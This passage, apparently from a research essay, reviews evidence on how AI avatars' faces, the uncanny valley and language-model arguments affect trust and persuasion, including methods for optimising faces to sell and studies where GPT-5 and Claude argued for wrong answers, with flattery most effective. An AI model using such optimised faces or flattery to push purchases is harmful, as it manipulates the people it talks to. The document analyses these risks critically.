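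The simplest method is to generate many faces, have people rate how trustworthy they look, and keep the best. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 40 faces will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 230 faces, the number of avatars in Synthesia's catalogue, will on average be about 2.8 above it, so a company gets most of the benefit from the first few dozen. It would need many raters for each face, since any two people agree only modestly about who looks trustworthy.

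A more precise method is to fit a model to the ratings and use it to edit the face. Peterson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Deep Models of Superficial Face Judgments*. The idea is the same as in Oosterhof and Todorov's face space, but it works with photorealistic pictures. Each generated face corresponds to a list of numbers inside the generator. After people have rated enough faces, the researchers can calculate how strongly each number goes with a higher rating:

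predicted rating = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*z*ₙ

The *z* values are the face's numbers, *a* is a starting value, and the *b* values are the weights the researchers calculate. Together the weights give the trustworthy direction, and the generator redraws the face after each move along it. The same procedure works for any trait that people rate fairly consistently, such as competence.

The older method changed only the shape of a bare computer-made head. A photorealistic generator also controls skin, hair, lighting and expression, so an edit can change all of them at once. If raters trust smiling faces, the trustworthy direction will include a smile, and if they are prejudiced against some group, it will lead away from that group's features. Subtracting the part of the direction that produces an unwanted feature removes that feature from the edit. Suppose two numbers describe each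 face, the first number controls smiling, and the trustworthy direction is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the smile leaves (0, 0.6), which still raises the predicted rating but no longer changes the smile.

Small edits to a face can affect important judgements, such as how employable someone seems. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance Between Real and AI‐Generated Orthodontic Treatment*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues (2026) compared real pictures of patients after dental treatment with AI-generated pictures of the results. Participants found the people in the generated pictures more attractive and preferred them when judging employability, though they were giving opinions rather than making hiring decisions.

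A model fitted to ratings predicts only what raters say about a picture. The edited face is no evidence of honesty, because a dishonest seller can copy it as easily as an honest one can. The model may also become less reliable with larger edits, because few of the rated faces looked so extreme. In Oosterhof and Todorov's check, ratings levelled off at the trustworthy end.

### How sales tests could find the same face

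The supplement company could also end up with a trustworthy-looking face by selecting for sales alone, as in the forty-face procedure. Its software would show each caller one of 40 generated faces, record who buys, and gradually show the faces that sell best to more callers. If people buy more readily from a face they trust, the software will come to favour trustworthy-looking faces.

If 5% of callers normally buy, the company would need about 31,000 calls per face to have a good chance of detecting a face that raises the rate to 5.5%. Detecting one that raises it to 7% would take about 2,200. The Japanese retailer's voice agent served 30,000 shoppers in two weeks, which would be only 750 for each of 40 faces. With so few calls per face, the highest purchase rate would be about 6.7% by chance, even if all 40 faces were equally effective.

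A small company could therefore easily keep a face that doesn't improve its results. It would be better at ruling out faces that put many people off. A vendor that pooled results from hundreds of client companies would have enough calls to detect small advantages too.

The face that wins such a test may not be the one that looks most trustworthy. Callers may respond more to beauty, apparent expertise, or a face that arouses pity, as Xiaohai's tearful face seems designed to do. There is little published evidence on which faces these tests select. *Eye-Tracking Analysis of Visual Attention and Preference* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares how people look at and choose between advertisements with human-made, AI-generated and AI-refined figures, but people may look at or prefer an advertisement without buying the product.

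The company can also go beyond its first 40 faces. It can take the face that sold the most, generate slightly altered versions, test those on the next callers and repeat. Each round moves the face a little further in whatever direction raises sales. This is close to what Peterson and colleagues did with ratings, except that their raters knew they were judging faces, while the callers would think they were only deciding whether to buy a supplement.

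## Whether the uncanny valley protects people

Artificial faces that look almost human can make viewers uneasy, and an uneasy caller might hang up before hearing a pitch for a supplement. This unease could protect people from a persuasive face without regulation, but only if companies use faces that cause it and the unease is strong enough to change what people do.

### Mori's curve

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a figure more as it becomes more human, until it looks almost human and they start to find it unpleasant. On a graph with human likeness along the bottom and liking up the side, the line starts low, with industrial robots that look like machines, and climbs through toy robots to a first peak. It then drops steeply. Figures at the bottom of the drop give people what Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, call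 a "cold, eerie, repellent feeling". The line then climbs to a second, higher peak, where nobody can tell the figure from a healthy person. The drop between the two peaks is the uncanny valley.

One of Mori's examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it and finds it cold. He expected movement to make the valley deeper, which matters for an avatar that talks and nods. The curve was a conjecture that Mori had no measurements to support. He advised designers to aim for the first peak instead of risking the valley to reach the second.

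Because the line rises, falls and rises again, a study that compares only two figures can find almost anything. Suppose people's liking, out of 10, is 3 for a machine-like robot, 6 for a cartoon character, 2 for a crude digital human and 8 for a flawless one. Comparing the robot with the cartoon suggests that looking human helps, while comparing the cartoon with the crude human suggests that it hurts. Comparing the cartoon with the flawless human suggests that it helps again, and misses the valley in between. Researchers who want to detect the whole shape usually fit a curve to many figures:

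liking = *a* + *b*₁*h* + *b*₂*h*² + *b*₃*h*³

Here *h* is human likeness, and the researchers estimate the *a* and *b* values. The squared term lets the curve bend once and the cubed term lets it bend again, so it can have both a peak and a valley. With only two levels of likeness, a straight line always fits perfectly.

### Why near-human figures disturb people

One explanation for the uncanny valley is that the figure's features don't match. Photographic skin leads people to expect human eyes, lip movements and reaction times, so a fixed stare or a late answer stands out. The same stare would bother few people on a cartoon. *Balancing realism and trustworthiness* (Baake, Schmitt and Metag, 2025) cites a body of research that supports this view and finds that a figure's features need to be equally realistic.

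Another explanation is that people sort what they see into kinds, such as persons and machines, and may dislike a figure they can't place. If this is right, people should least like the faces they find hardest to classify, and the valley should shrink once researchers account for that difficulty. Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested this in a study of robot faces published in 2016. According to the summary on MindBlog (2015), people may have been confused about the faces in the valley, but the confusion did not explain why they disliked them.

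Diel and MacDorman tested the predictions of nine theories of the uncanny valley, and their results supported one based on configural processing, which means perceiving a face through the arrangement of its features. People have so much practice with faces that they notice small errors in the arrangement. This could also explain why artificial animals can seem uncanny even though people know they aren't human. Evolutionary theories hold that the feeling is a defence, because a body that looks wrong may be a sign of danger.

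If mismatched features cause the unease, the deployer of an AI agent can remove it by making the whole figure equally realistic, whether as a cartoon or as something close to a film of a person. If the cause is doubt about whether the figure is human, telling callers at the start that they are talking to an AI might also remove the unease, and a disclosure rule would then make the agent more comfortable to deal with. Mathur and Reichling's result makes this less likely, and viewers have found a physician's avatar eerie even when they knew it was an AI.

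### How well the evidence supports the curve

*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 results from 72 studies. On average, people reacted about one standard deviation more negatively to the uncanny figures than to the comparison figures, which is a large effect. If reactions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reaction to an uncanny figure would be more negative than a randomly chosen reaction to a comparison figure about three times in four.

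The average combines studies that used 39 different measures of feeling and ten different ways of making the figures. The effect was largest when researchers distorted faces, which a company is very unlikely to do to its own sales agent. The average therefore estimates how strongly people react to a figure in the valley, but not how many commercial avatars are in it.

Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2024) pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, all of which used the same questionnaire scales for human likeness and likeability. People liked robots more as they became more human-like, up to a moderate degree of likeness. Too few studies included very human-like robots to show whether liking falls after that. These results are consistent with those of Diel and colleagues, because the data mostly cover robots less human-like than those in the uncanny valley.

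Mathur and Reichling covered more of the curve in a single study by using photographs of 80 real robots that varied widely in how human they looked. According to Slate (2015), many earlier studies had blended robot and human faces on a computer, which often left unnatural distortions. People may have disliked the distortions rather than the near-human look. In *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners*, Mathur (2017) reports a valley in likeability ratings for both the real robots and a controlled set of edited faces.

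The study also included a trust game in which participants played with artificial partners whose faces varied in human likeness, according to iCog, a blog hosted by the University of Sheffield. The valley also affected participants' investments, but apparently only slightly. Mathur and Reichling call the valley in likeability "robust" but write only that it "may subtly alter" how far people trust robots.

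For the supplement company's callers, the investments matter more than the ratings, because disliking an agent doesn't protect someone who still buys from it. The participants also had little information besides the robot's face. When Rezlescu and colleagues gave participants a partner's record, the effect of the face shrank by about 85%. A subtle effect of eeriness could similarly become too small to notice once people hear the agent's offer.

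Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”* treats the loss of trust as a problem to solve, because people will need to trust robots that provide medical care at home or carry out rescues. An eerie face would make people trust a swindler's avatar less, which someone worried about manipulation might welcome, but it would also make them trust a nursing robot less.

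### Realistic and cartoon-like avatars

Baake and colleagues tested on-screen avatars, which are closer to a sales agent than robots are. They expected people to trust cartoon-like avatars more than realistic ones. In early 2024 they showed each of 491 adults in Germany one of four one-minute videos, in which an avatar explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The avatar was male or female, and realistic or cartoon-like. All four videos used the same script, and none was labelled as made by AI.

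Participants then rated the speaker's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and the realistic avatars scored higher on all three. Of the variation in ratings that the other factors didn't explain, realism explained 1.1% for expertise, 2.6% for integrity and 4.1% for benevolence. These are small to moderate effects, equivalent to gaps of roughly 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

The apparent benefit of realism for expertise may have come from the woman's avatar alone. The cartoon-like man had the highest average expertise score of the four avatars, 3.91 out of 5, and the cartoon-like woman had the lowest, 3.44. Since there was only one video of each avatar, a single badly animated cartoon could have produced the difference. About a fifth of the participants are also missing from the main analyses, probably because many answered "don't know" to some questions.

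Baake and colleagues see no sign of the uncanny valley in these results, but they tested only two levels of realism, which is too few to reveal its shape. The avatars they call highly realistic scored only 2.90 on a five-point realism scale, compared with 2.07 for the cartoon-like ones. Trust could rise between those two scores and still fall at a score of 4. They accept that their avatars may not have been realistic enough to seem uncanny. They also mention the idea that discomfort makes people examine an agent's claims more carefully, but they found no evidence of such a safeguard here.

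Some newer experiments recorded what people did as well as what they thought. De Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, gave participants a headset that showed two virtual advisers in the real room. Both were copies of the same actor, one a three-dimensional recording and the other a detailed computer-animated character. Participants had to disconnect cables in boxes that flashed, vibrated and beeped faster as time ran out, while the advisers gave conflicting advice.

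The researchers found no detectable difference in how much participants trusted the two advisers. Participants switched between them rather than settling on one. De Souza Cardoso and colleagues suggest that time pressure and competing instructions can matter more than an adviser's appearance. The study was preliminary, and both advisers looked detailed and human, so it compared two nearby points on Mori's curve. Participants might have trusted either adviser more or less than a simple cartoon.

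De Souza Cardoso and colleagues also describe a study by Canales and colleagues in which people facing a high-stakes decision often preferred moderately stylised avatars to both highly realistic ones and caricatures. This fits Mori's curve around its first peak, where liking rises and then begins to fall.

In *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people virtual-reality versions of Sheldon Cooper, a character from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. His visual style affected how much they trusted him, but whether his voice was cloned or synthesised did not. The distance participants kept from him did not simply shrink as trust grew. Sheldon is a special case because viewers may already know what he should look like, but the distance result is another reason not to assume that people's behaviour will match their ratings.

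### Griffin and the far side of the valley

Griffin, the video model that Tavus presented in October 2026, may be realistic enough to get past the uncanny valley. DeepTech's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了* (2026) describes how Tavus tested Griffin-Lite, a preview version. The company recruited people through an independent research platform and told them they would have a one-minute video call with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards they answered questions about the other person, and only the last question was about whether they had thought that person might not be real.

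Of the 54 people who talked to Griffin-Lite, 26 took it for a human, which is 48%. With so few people, the true rate could be quite different. The usual calculation of the uncertainty takes the observed share, *p*, and the number of people, *n*:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.481 × 0.519 / 54) ≈ 0.068

95% confidence interval = 0.481 ± 1.96 × 0.068, or about 35% to 61%

In the same test, only one of 41 people (2.4%) took Tavus's previous system for a human. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, but the difference between the two systems is much too large to be due to chance.

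Tavus's *Griffin* calls this the first time a model has passed a real-time video Turing test, which measures whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. But Tavus did not include any human callers for comparison. In one text-only test, participants judged real people to be human only 71% of the time. Griffin-Lite's 48% would be fairly close to human callers' score if they had also scored about 70% in Tavus's test, but only about half their score if they had reached 98%. So the test shows a big improvement over the old system, but not that Griffin-Lite seems as human as a person does.

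Participants expected to meet another person, so they had little reason to be suspicious, which may have raised the score. The final question may have lowered it by leading some of them to remember doubts they hadn't really had during the call. DeepTech reports that most of those who grew suspicious did so within the first 20 seconds. A longer call would give people more chances to notice something wrong, although a caller with sore joints may be thinking about the supplement rather than the face.

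Timing seems to be one of the remaining flaws. In an NVIDIA benchmark based on clips from real video calls, language models score an AI agent's behaviour out of 5. Griffin-Lite scored 3.83, compared with 3.92 for humans, but its median response time was about 1.9 seconds, while people took about 0.9. The virtual friend Alex in Arora and colleagues' experiment was about as slow as Griffin-Lite. If the mismatch explanation is right, a delay like this should become more disturbing as the face becomes more realistic, because people expect human timing from a human-looking face.

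In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that there is no legitimate use for an avatar that people can't tell from a real person. He expects scammers to be very successful with such avatars, especially if they target older people. Tavus's results don't show that Griffin is indistinguishable from a person, since about half of the participants did not take it for a human even after a minute. But a scammer doesn't need to fool everyone, and can give up on those who notice and keep talking to the rest.

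The test also measured what people believed about the caller, not whether they felt uneasy. Some of the 28 people who did not take Griffin-Lite for a human may still have found it pleasant, just as McGuire and colleagues' participants trusted diffusion faces more than GAN faces that looked more real to them.

Tavus has given the preview of Griffin only to selected testers. DeepTech reports that the company is holding back a wider release because people could so easily believe they were talking to a human. Companies on Tavus's commercial platform still use the older technology, which hardly anyone in Tavus's test took for a person, so it may be more likely than Griffin to seem uncanny. Yet the platform has more than 150,000 developers and business users, which suggests that many of them don't expect its avatars to drive customers away.

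### When unease could act as a brake

Unease is most likely to protect people from a crude human avatar, with realistic skin but stiff eyes or lips that lag behind the voice. It would help most at the start of a call that the person is free to end. It would help less if a patient had to go through the avatar to book an appointment, because leaving would mean going without the appointment.

A deployer can avoid the uncanny valley by using either a face realistic enough that few people notice anything wrong or an obvious cartoon. Baake and colleagues cite research in which people trusted realistic agents more in formal settings, such as medical tasks, while stylised agents did better in informal ones, so a company could choose a face to suit the setting. A company that chose a cartoon could still exploit facial trustworthiness. In Rezlescu and colleagues' study, participants favoured trustworthy-looking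 partners even though all the faces were plainly computer-drawn.

The company might avoid the uncanny valley without knowing about it. If a face were so eerie that it halved the purchase rate from 5% to 2.5%, the forty-face procedure would need only about 900 calls per face to detect it, far fewer than it would need to detect a face that sells slightly better than the rest. An agent as busy as the Japanese retailer's could make 900 calls with each of the forty faces in about two and a half weeks.

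Even an eerie agent may get people to do what it asks. Someone can dislike a salesperson and still buy because the price seems good or they are in a lot of pain. The evidence so far fits this. In Mathur and Reichling's study, the valley was clear in what people said they liked but subtle in what they did with money. No study described here has tested whether an eerie AI agent sells less during a real conversation. If it does, a deployer that initiates the calls might make up the lost sales by calling more people. An agent that loses half its sales to unease would need to call twice as many, and with no human staff on the line the extra calls may cost little.

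The unease also depends on how well the avatar imitates a person, which has little to do with the honesty of whoever deployed it. A well-meaning clinic with an outdated avatar could put off patients who would have benefited from its advice, while a fraudster with a more convincing avatar might not put anyone off.

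## What a face adds to an AI that persuades

Language models can persuade people through text alone, and in recent experiments they did it better than human persuaders. If nearly all of the persuasion comes from the words, the supplement company gains little from choosing its agent's face carefully.

### How much words can do alone

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of their answers by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change them afterwards. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was right. In one of the four experiments, the adviser was either OpenAI's language model GPT-5 or another participant. The 263 people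 who received the advice ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 65% of the time after talking to a human.

Those percentages include discussions in which the adviser defended the answer the participant had already given, so they overstate how many people changed their minds. In the final discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The researchers referred to both GPT-5 and the human advisers only as "an advisor". GPT-5 persuaded about 71% of people in that discussion, and the human advisers about 48%. GPT-5 was this persuasive even though it had no face and 94% of those who had talked to it correctly said afterwards that it was an AI.

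*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gap when quiz takers earned more for correct answers and human persuaders earned more when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time when they chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 59.9% of the time when they chatted with a human. Claude's lead was larger when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7% versus 35.4%). Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones are probably more persuasive. Jones and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies led by Hackenburg, in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as expert consultants and debaters did.

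People can be swayed both by the fact that an AI is giving advice and by the conversation with it. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues picked the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had an AI argue for the wrong answer. Students were 95% confident on average before they heard from the AI. Of those who discussed the question with it, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message in which the AI named that answer.

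The two teams point to different reasons for the models' success. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude expressed more conviction than people did, while Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones, which left more room for facts and reasons. A deployer can get all of these advantages without giving the AI a face.

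Students became better at resisting bad advice only if they found out the right answers. When they got feedback after each question, 67% accepted a wrong answer from an AI that had been right four times before, and 21% accepted one from an AI that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Supplement buyers get little reliable feedback, so an agent's words might keep persuading them for a long time.

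These results are good evidence that AI persuades mainly through words, and that in some settings a face can add very little. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback and used the question each participant was least sure about, the AI persuaded about 89% of people, so even a perfect face could add only 11 percentage points. But few sales calls have such a high success rate. If 5% of callers normally buy, a better face, voice or argument might still win over any of the other 95%.

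A trustworthy face could also help an AI agent persuade people by keeping them in the conversation longer. Text experiments would not detect this effect, because researchers pay participants to stay in the chat and read what the persuader writes. On a real call, someone can hang up after ten seconds, before hearing the argument.

### How people rate a visible agent

Experiments on visible agents could show what a face adds, but most of them compare an avatar with a real person. That comparison is useful to a clinic that is thinking of replacing its doctor's videos. The supplement company has already decided to use an AI, so it needs to know whether to show a face, and which one. Many of the experiments also collect only ratings.

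The largest of these studies, *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026), used human speakers. It showed 2,000 people in the United States short videos of strangers telling a true or an invented story about someone they knew. Some videos were the original recordings, set in a mock video call. In others, Microsoft Teams had smoothed the speaker's skin and replaced the background, or had replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. The researchers designed each avatar to resemble the speaker, and the stories were the same in every version.

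Participants rated how trustworthy the speakers seemed, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. When each participant saw only one kind of video, speakers averaged 0.51 in the original recordings and 0.485 as avatars. The gap was wider when participants saw a mixture, with averages of 0.50 for the recordings and 0.42 for the avatars. Retouching made a reliable difference only in the mixture, and that difference was small. A company may therefore lose more trust by using an obvious avatar while its competitors still put human staff on camera than it would if everybody used avatars.

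However, participants believed the avatars about as often as they believed the people. In the mixed group, they judged 57.7% of the avatars' stories to be true, compared with 59.7% of the stories in the original recordings, and chance could easily explain the difference. Participants had a reason to take this question seriously, because they could earn a $2 bonus by judging at least five of the six stories correctly, while the trust rating earned them nothing.

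Navajas Fernández and colleagues distinguish trust in a speaker from belief in what the speaker says, and here only trust changed. This fits the view that people judge a statement by its content, though they may also have judged it by the speaker's voice. It is less clear what would happen in a sales call, because the speakers in the videos talked about their friends and asked for nothing. Someone can believe everything a seller says about a supplement without trusting the seller enough to give them a card number.

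### Familiar faces and white coats

An AI agent can also gain trust by having the face of someone the user already knows. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual reality experiment with two AI agents. One looked and sounded like a professor of game development whom the participants knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable, although both agents had the same knowledge of game development.

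The researchers changed the look and the voice together, so the results can't be attributed to the face alone. Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, says that a few distinctive features, such as thick-framed glasses, a beret or an unusual hairstyle, especially helped make an agent seem familiar. If so, a deployer might not need to copy a person exactly to make an agent seem familiar.

The professor presumably earned the students' trust by teaching them, and the agent benefits from that trust without having earned it. Using the professor's face is closer to making a deepfake than to inventing a stranger. It may do no harm if the professor agrees and the agent knows the subject. But the supplement company could do the same with the face of a doctor who appears on local television, and callers who already trusted the doctor couldn't tell that the doctor had nothing to do with the product. Like Gao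 and colleagues' work with a virtual Sheldon Cooper, the experiment with the professor can't show how much the shape of a face affects trust.

Clothes can have a large effect too. In *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, Ozono, Schindler and colleagues asked 66 people from Japan, Germany, Russia and Egypt how willing they would be to take health advice from each of 12 avatars shown in pictures. The set included men and women of Asian, white and Arab appearance, with one version of each in a white coat and another in a white T-shirt. In all four national groups, the six avatars in white coats ranked highest.

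Japanese participants preferred the avatar of an Asian woman, Germans and Egyptians preferred the Asian man, and Russians preferred the Arab man, whose beard made him look older. Almost every avatar also looked older in a white coat, and many participants associated age with experience. A few thought the avatars in T-shirts looked like gym trainers and so might be worth listening to about health.

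The groups were small, with only 11 Germans, for example, and no participant received any advice. Still, the result suggests that a deployer could gain more from changing an avatar's costume than from adjusting its face, even though a white coat on an avatar is not evidence of expertise.

### What people say they would do

Intentions are closer to behaviour than ratings are. In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) tested whether an avatar could persuade people in China to get screened for pancreatic cancer. They filmed a man recommending it and made an AI avatar that looked like him. He appeared either as an oncologist in a white coat or as a blogger in casual clothes. Each of the 211 people in the analysis watched one video, and the researchers told them all that the man himself had written the message.

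Participants then answered three questions about their intentions, such as how likely they were to look up screening at nearby hospitals in the next week. Their answers averaged 5.80 out of 7 after the real man's video and 5.44 after the avatar's. Only the avatar videos had a notice that AI had generated them, as Chinese rules require, so the lower score could come from the notice, the avatar's looks or both. The researchers also removed the few participants who misidentified the speaker, so the result can't show how well an avatar does with people who take it for a person.

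Wang and colleagues think perceived responsibility explains the difference in intentions. They asked participants how responsible the speaker was for the accuracy of the information and its possible effects. Participants held the avatar less responsible than the man, and the gap was nearly three times as large when he appeared as an oncologist. After the researchers accounted for these ratings, the remaining difference in intentions could be due to chance. Ratings of trustworthiness did not clearly explain the difference.

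Participants answered the questions about responsibility and intentions in the same questionnaire, so people who liked the advice may have given higher scores to everything. The explanation is still plausible, because a doctor can lose patients or a licence for giving bad advice and an avatar can't. If people care about this, an AI agent would be at a disadvantage even with a very trustworthy face. A deployer might reduce the disadvantage by naming a doctor who takes responsibility for the advice, which would again rely on words rather than the face.

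Ozono and colleagues compared human speakers with avatars in a separate experiment with 102 people from the same four countries. Participants watched eight videos, each under a minute long, which encouraged them to eat vegetables before the rest of a meal. A human presented four of the videos and an avatar presented the other four. Each speaker made a plain case in one video. In the other three, the speaker added that the habit was popular, gave data on blood sugar, or cited a professor. Participants said before and after watching how much they wanted to try the habit.

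The human speakers generally seemed more trustworthy in all four groups, and the avatars were less persuasive. Egyptian participants resisted the avatars least. The evidence is weak because more than half of the participants were Japanese, and about 89% of the Japanese group already knew about the diet. The form of the argument also seemed to matter. Germans responded to data and to the professor, while many Japanese and Russian participants became suspicious when they heard that the habit was popular.

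The human speakers' faces were also partly artificial. The researchers had replaced them using deepfake software and altered the speakers' voices so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Participants were therefore comparing an artificial face that looked like a person with one that looked like a character from an animated film. The results may reflect the style of the avatars more than how people respond to artificial faces in general.

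### What people do with money

Javor, Ransmayr and colleagues (2016), in *Parkinson Patients’ Initial Trust in Avatars*, measured people's behavior in a trust game. Twenty people with Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people, mostly around 70 years old, played 32 rounds each. In every round they had €10 and could send some of it to a partner, pictured with either a photograph of a face or an avatar's face. The researchers told them that every partner was human, but a computer played them all.

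The healthy players sent an average of €5.53 to the photographs and €4.94 to the avatars. With so few people, this difference could be chance. The reported test result implies that the true difference could plausibly be anything from €1.40 less for avatars to about 20 cents more. The patients sent an average of €3.43 to the photographs and €4.91 to the avatars, so they trusted human faces much less than the healthy players did, but trusted avatars about as much.

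Javor and colleagues considered whether companies could exploit this and concluded that using avatar salespeople with Parkinson's patients raises no particular ethical problem, because patients trust avatars only as much as healthy people do. This conclusion seems too quick. The patients sent 43% more to an avatar than to a human face, so a dishonest seller who switched from photographs to avatars could expect to take more of their money. Trusting avatars only as much as healthy people do would not protect patients from such a seller. If the result holds up, avatars could also help a clinic whose patients are wary of its staff, which is the use the researchers had in mind.

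The study used photographs and avatars that people had rated as equally trustworthy. This made the comparison fair, but the study can't show whether a trustworthy-looking avatar receives more money than an untrustworthy-looking one. The faces were also silent, and participants thought a person was behind each of them.

Two studies of AI fundraisers included a conversation. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people chat by text for three minutes with an AI agent raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The agent's language was either optimistic or pessimistic. Before the chat, some participants saw a generated picture of a polar bear with two cubs, in either a happy or a distressing scene, and others saw none. After the chat, everyone decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

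People trusted the optimistic agent more and thought it more competent. They also gave it slightly more, €5.42 compared with €4.82, but this difference could be due to chance. Given the spread of the donations, the optimistic agent's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to €1.37. Participants who saw no picture donated the most, and reliably more than those who saw the distressing one.

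The experiment shows that adding a picture to a persuasive conversation can reduce what people give, so a company shouldn't assume that a visible agent will always sell more than a voice. But the pictures showed bears, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the agent's face.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 360 people and no pictures. The eight agents sounded either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. These differences changed what people thought and felt about the agents but did not reliably change their donation decisions. Participants trusted the pessimistic agents less but tended to give more, the opposite of the tendency in the earlier study. The tone of an agent's language probably has little consistent effect on donations.

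In both studies, people who thought the agent more competent also donated more. In the 2025 experiment, each extra point on the competence scale went with an extra €1.10. But the experiments give little evidence that making an agent seem more competent brings in more money, because generous people may both think well of the agent and give more. For the same reason, a face that raises an agent's ratings won't necessarily raise its sales.

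The results are easier to compare when converted to standard deviations. The conversions are rough because the studies measured different things in different ways.

| What differed | What people did | Difference in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human persuader, by text | Chose the persuader's answer | 0.38 higher for the AI | Liu and colleagues |
| Optimistic or pessimistic language | Rated their trust in the agent | 0.31 higher for optimistic | Genç and colleagues (2025) |
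| Optimistic or pessimistic language | Donated virtual money | 0.17 higher for optimistic (could be chance) | Genç and colleagues (2025) |
| Avatar or original video, seen in a mixture | Rated the speaker's trustworthiness | 0.30 lower for the avatar | Navajas Fernández and colleagues |
| Avatar or original video, seen in a mixture | Believed the story | 0.04 lower for the avatar (could be chance) | Navajas Fernández and colleagues |
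| Labelled avatar or real man | Said they intended to seek screening | 0.44 lower for the avatar | Wang and colleagues |
| Avatar or photograph, healthy players | Sent money | 0.38 lower for the avatar (could be chance) | Javor and colleagues |
| Avatar or photograph, Parkinson's patients | Sent money | About 0.8 higher for the avatar | Javor and colleagues |

Changing the visible speaker clearly altered ratings and intentions, but the only clear change in what people did with money was among 20 patients. This may be partly because researchers have looked less thoroughly for effects on behaviour. A study with 20 healthy players could easily miss an effect size of 0.2 or 0.3.

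### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied only how trustworthy a talking AI agent's face looked. The closest evidence is still the trust game by Rezlescu and colleagues, in which participants believed the silent faces they saw belonged to real students. To find out what a face adds, researchers would need to vary both the face and the quality of the arguments in one experiment, and include an agent with no face.

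The agent would have three versions: one with a trustworthy-looking face, one with an untrustworthy-looking face and one with only a voice. Each version would make a strong case for a product to some people and a weak case for the same product to others, which gives six groups. The table shows one possible result, with invented percentages of people who buy.

| | Untrustworthy face | Voice only | Trustworthy face |
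|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Weak arguments | 20% | 22% | 26% |

In this example, words matter far more than faces. With only a voice, strong arguments raise sales by 29 percentage points, while adding a trustworthy face to weak arguments raises them by 4. But the choice of face also matters more when the arguments are weak:

effect of the face with weak arguments: 26 − 20 = 6 points

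effect of the face with strong arguments: 52 − 50 = 2 points

difference between the two effects: 6 − 2 = 4 points

A result like this would support both the objection and the worry. Most of the agent's influence would come from its words, but a trustworthy face would help companies most when their case was poor. Other results would be more reassuring. If the face mattered only when the arguments were strong, it might be keeping people in the conversation long enough to hear good reasons, like the friendly face at the clinic. And if the choice of face made no difference to sales, whatever the agent said, companies would gain little by choosing one over the other.

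The experiment would need many different faces. With only one trustworthy-looking face and one untrustworthy-looking face, an odd hairstyle or a badly animated mouth could decide the result. Researchers could follow Rezlescu and colleagues and make a trustworthy and an untrustworthy version of each of 20 faces, so that every comparison involves the same invented person. They could also show each face with and without a smile, to separate the effect of facial structure from the effect of expression.

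The voice and the response time should be the same in every group. This is easiest with a chained system, in which the face is a separate part. Keeping the arguments the same is harder, because a language model adapts to what the user says, and people may talk differently to a face they like. The researchers could give the model a fixed list of strong or weak points to use. Other people could rate the transcripts without seeing the face, to check that the agent argued equally well in each group.

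Participants should know from the start that they are talking to an AI, since many companies will have to tell their customers this. They should also be free to end the call at any time, and the researchers should count anyone who leaves early as not buying. If the researchers analysed only the people who stayed to the end, they could miss whether a trustworthy face keeps people on the call longer.

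The outcome should be a decision with real consequences, and participants should make it before they rate the agent, so that the ratings don't influence it. Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues used a measure in *Knowledge is power?* that the researchers could adapt. Their 113 participants divided a fixed amount of time or another resource between three options. An AI agent on a screen then argued for the option they had given the least, and participants could change their decision. Someone might give three hours to cardio, two to strength training and one to flexibility, then move an hour to flexibility after the conversation. The size of the shift shows how far the agent persuaded them and can reveal changes too small to show in a yes-or-no choice.

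Vonschallen and colleagues varied the information the agent had rather than its appearance, and they used imaginary resources. A study of faces could have participants divide real money between funds or products and keep what they chose. Researchers could also vary the amount to test the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that a face matters less when more is at stake.

Such an experiment would have to be large. For a yes-or-no decision, the number of people needed for each face is roughly

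*n* = 2 × 7.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

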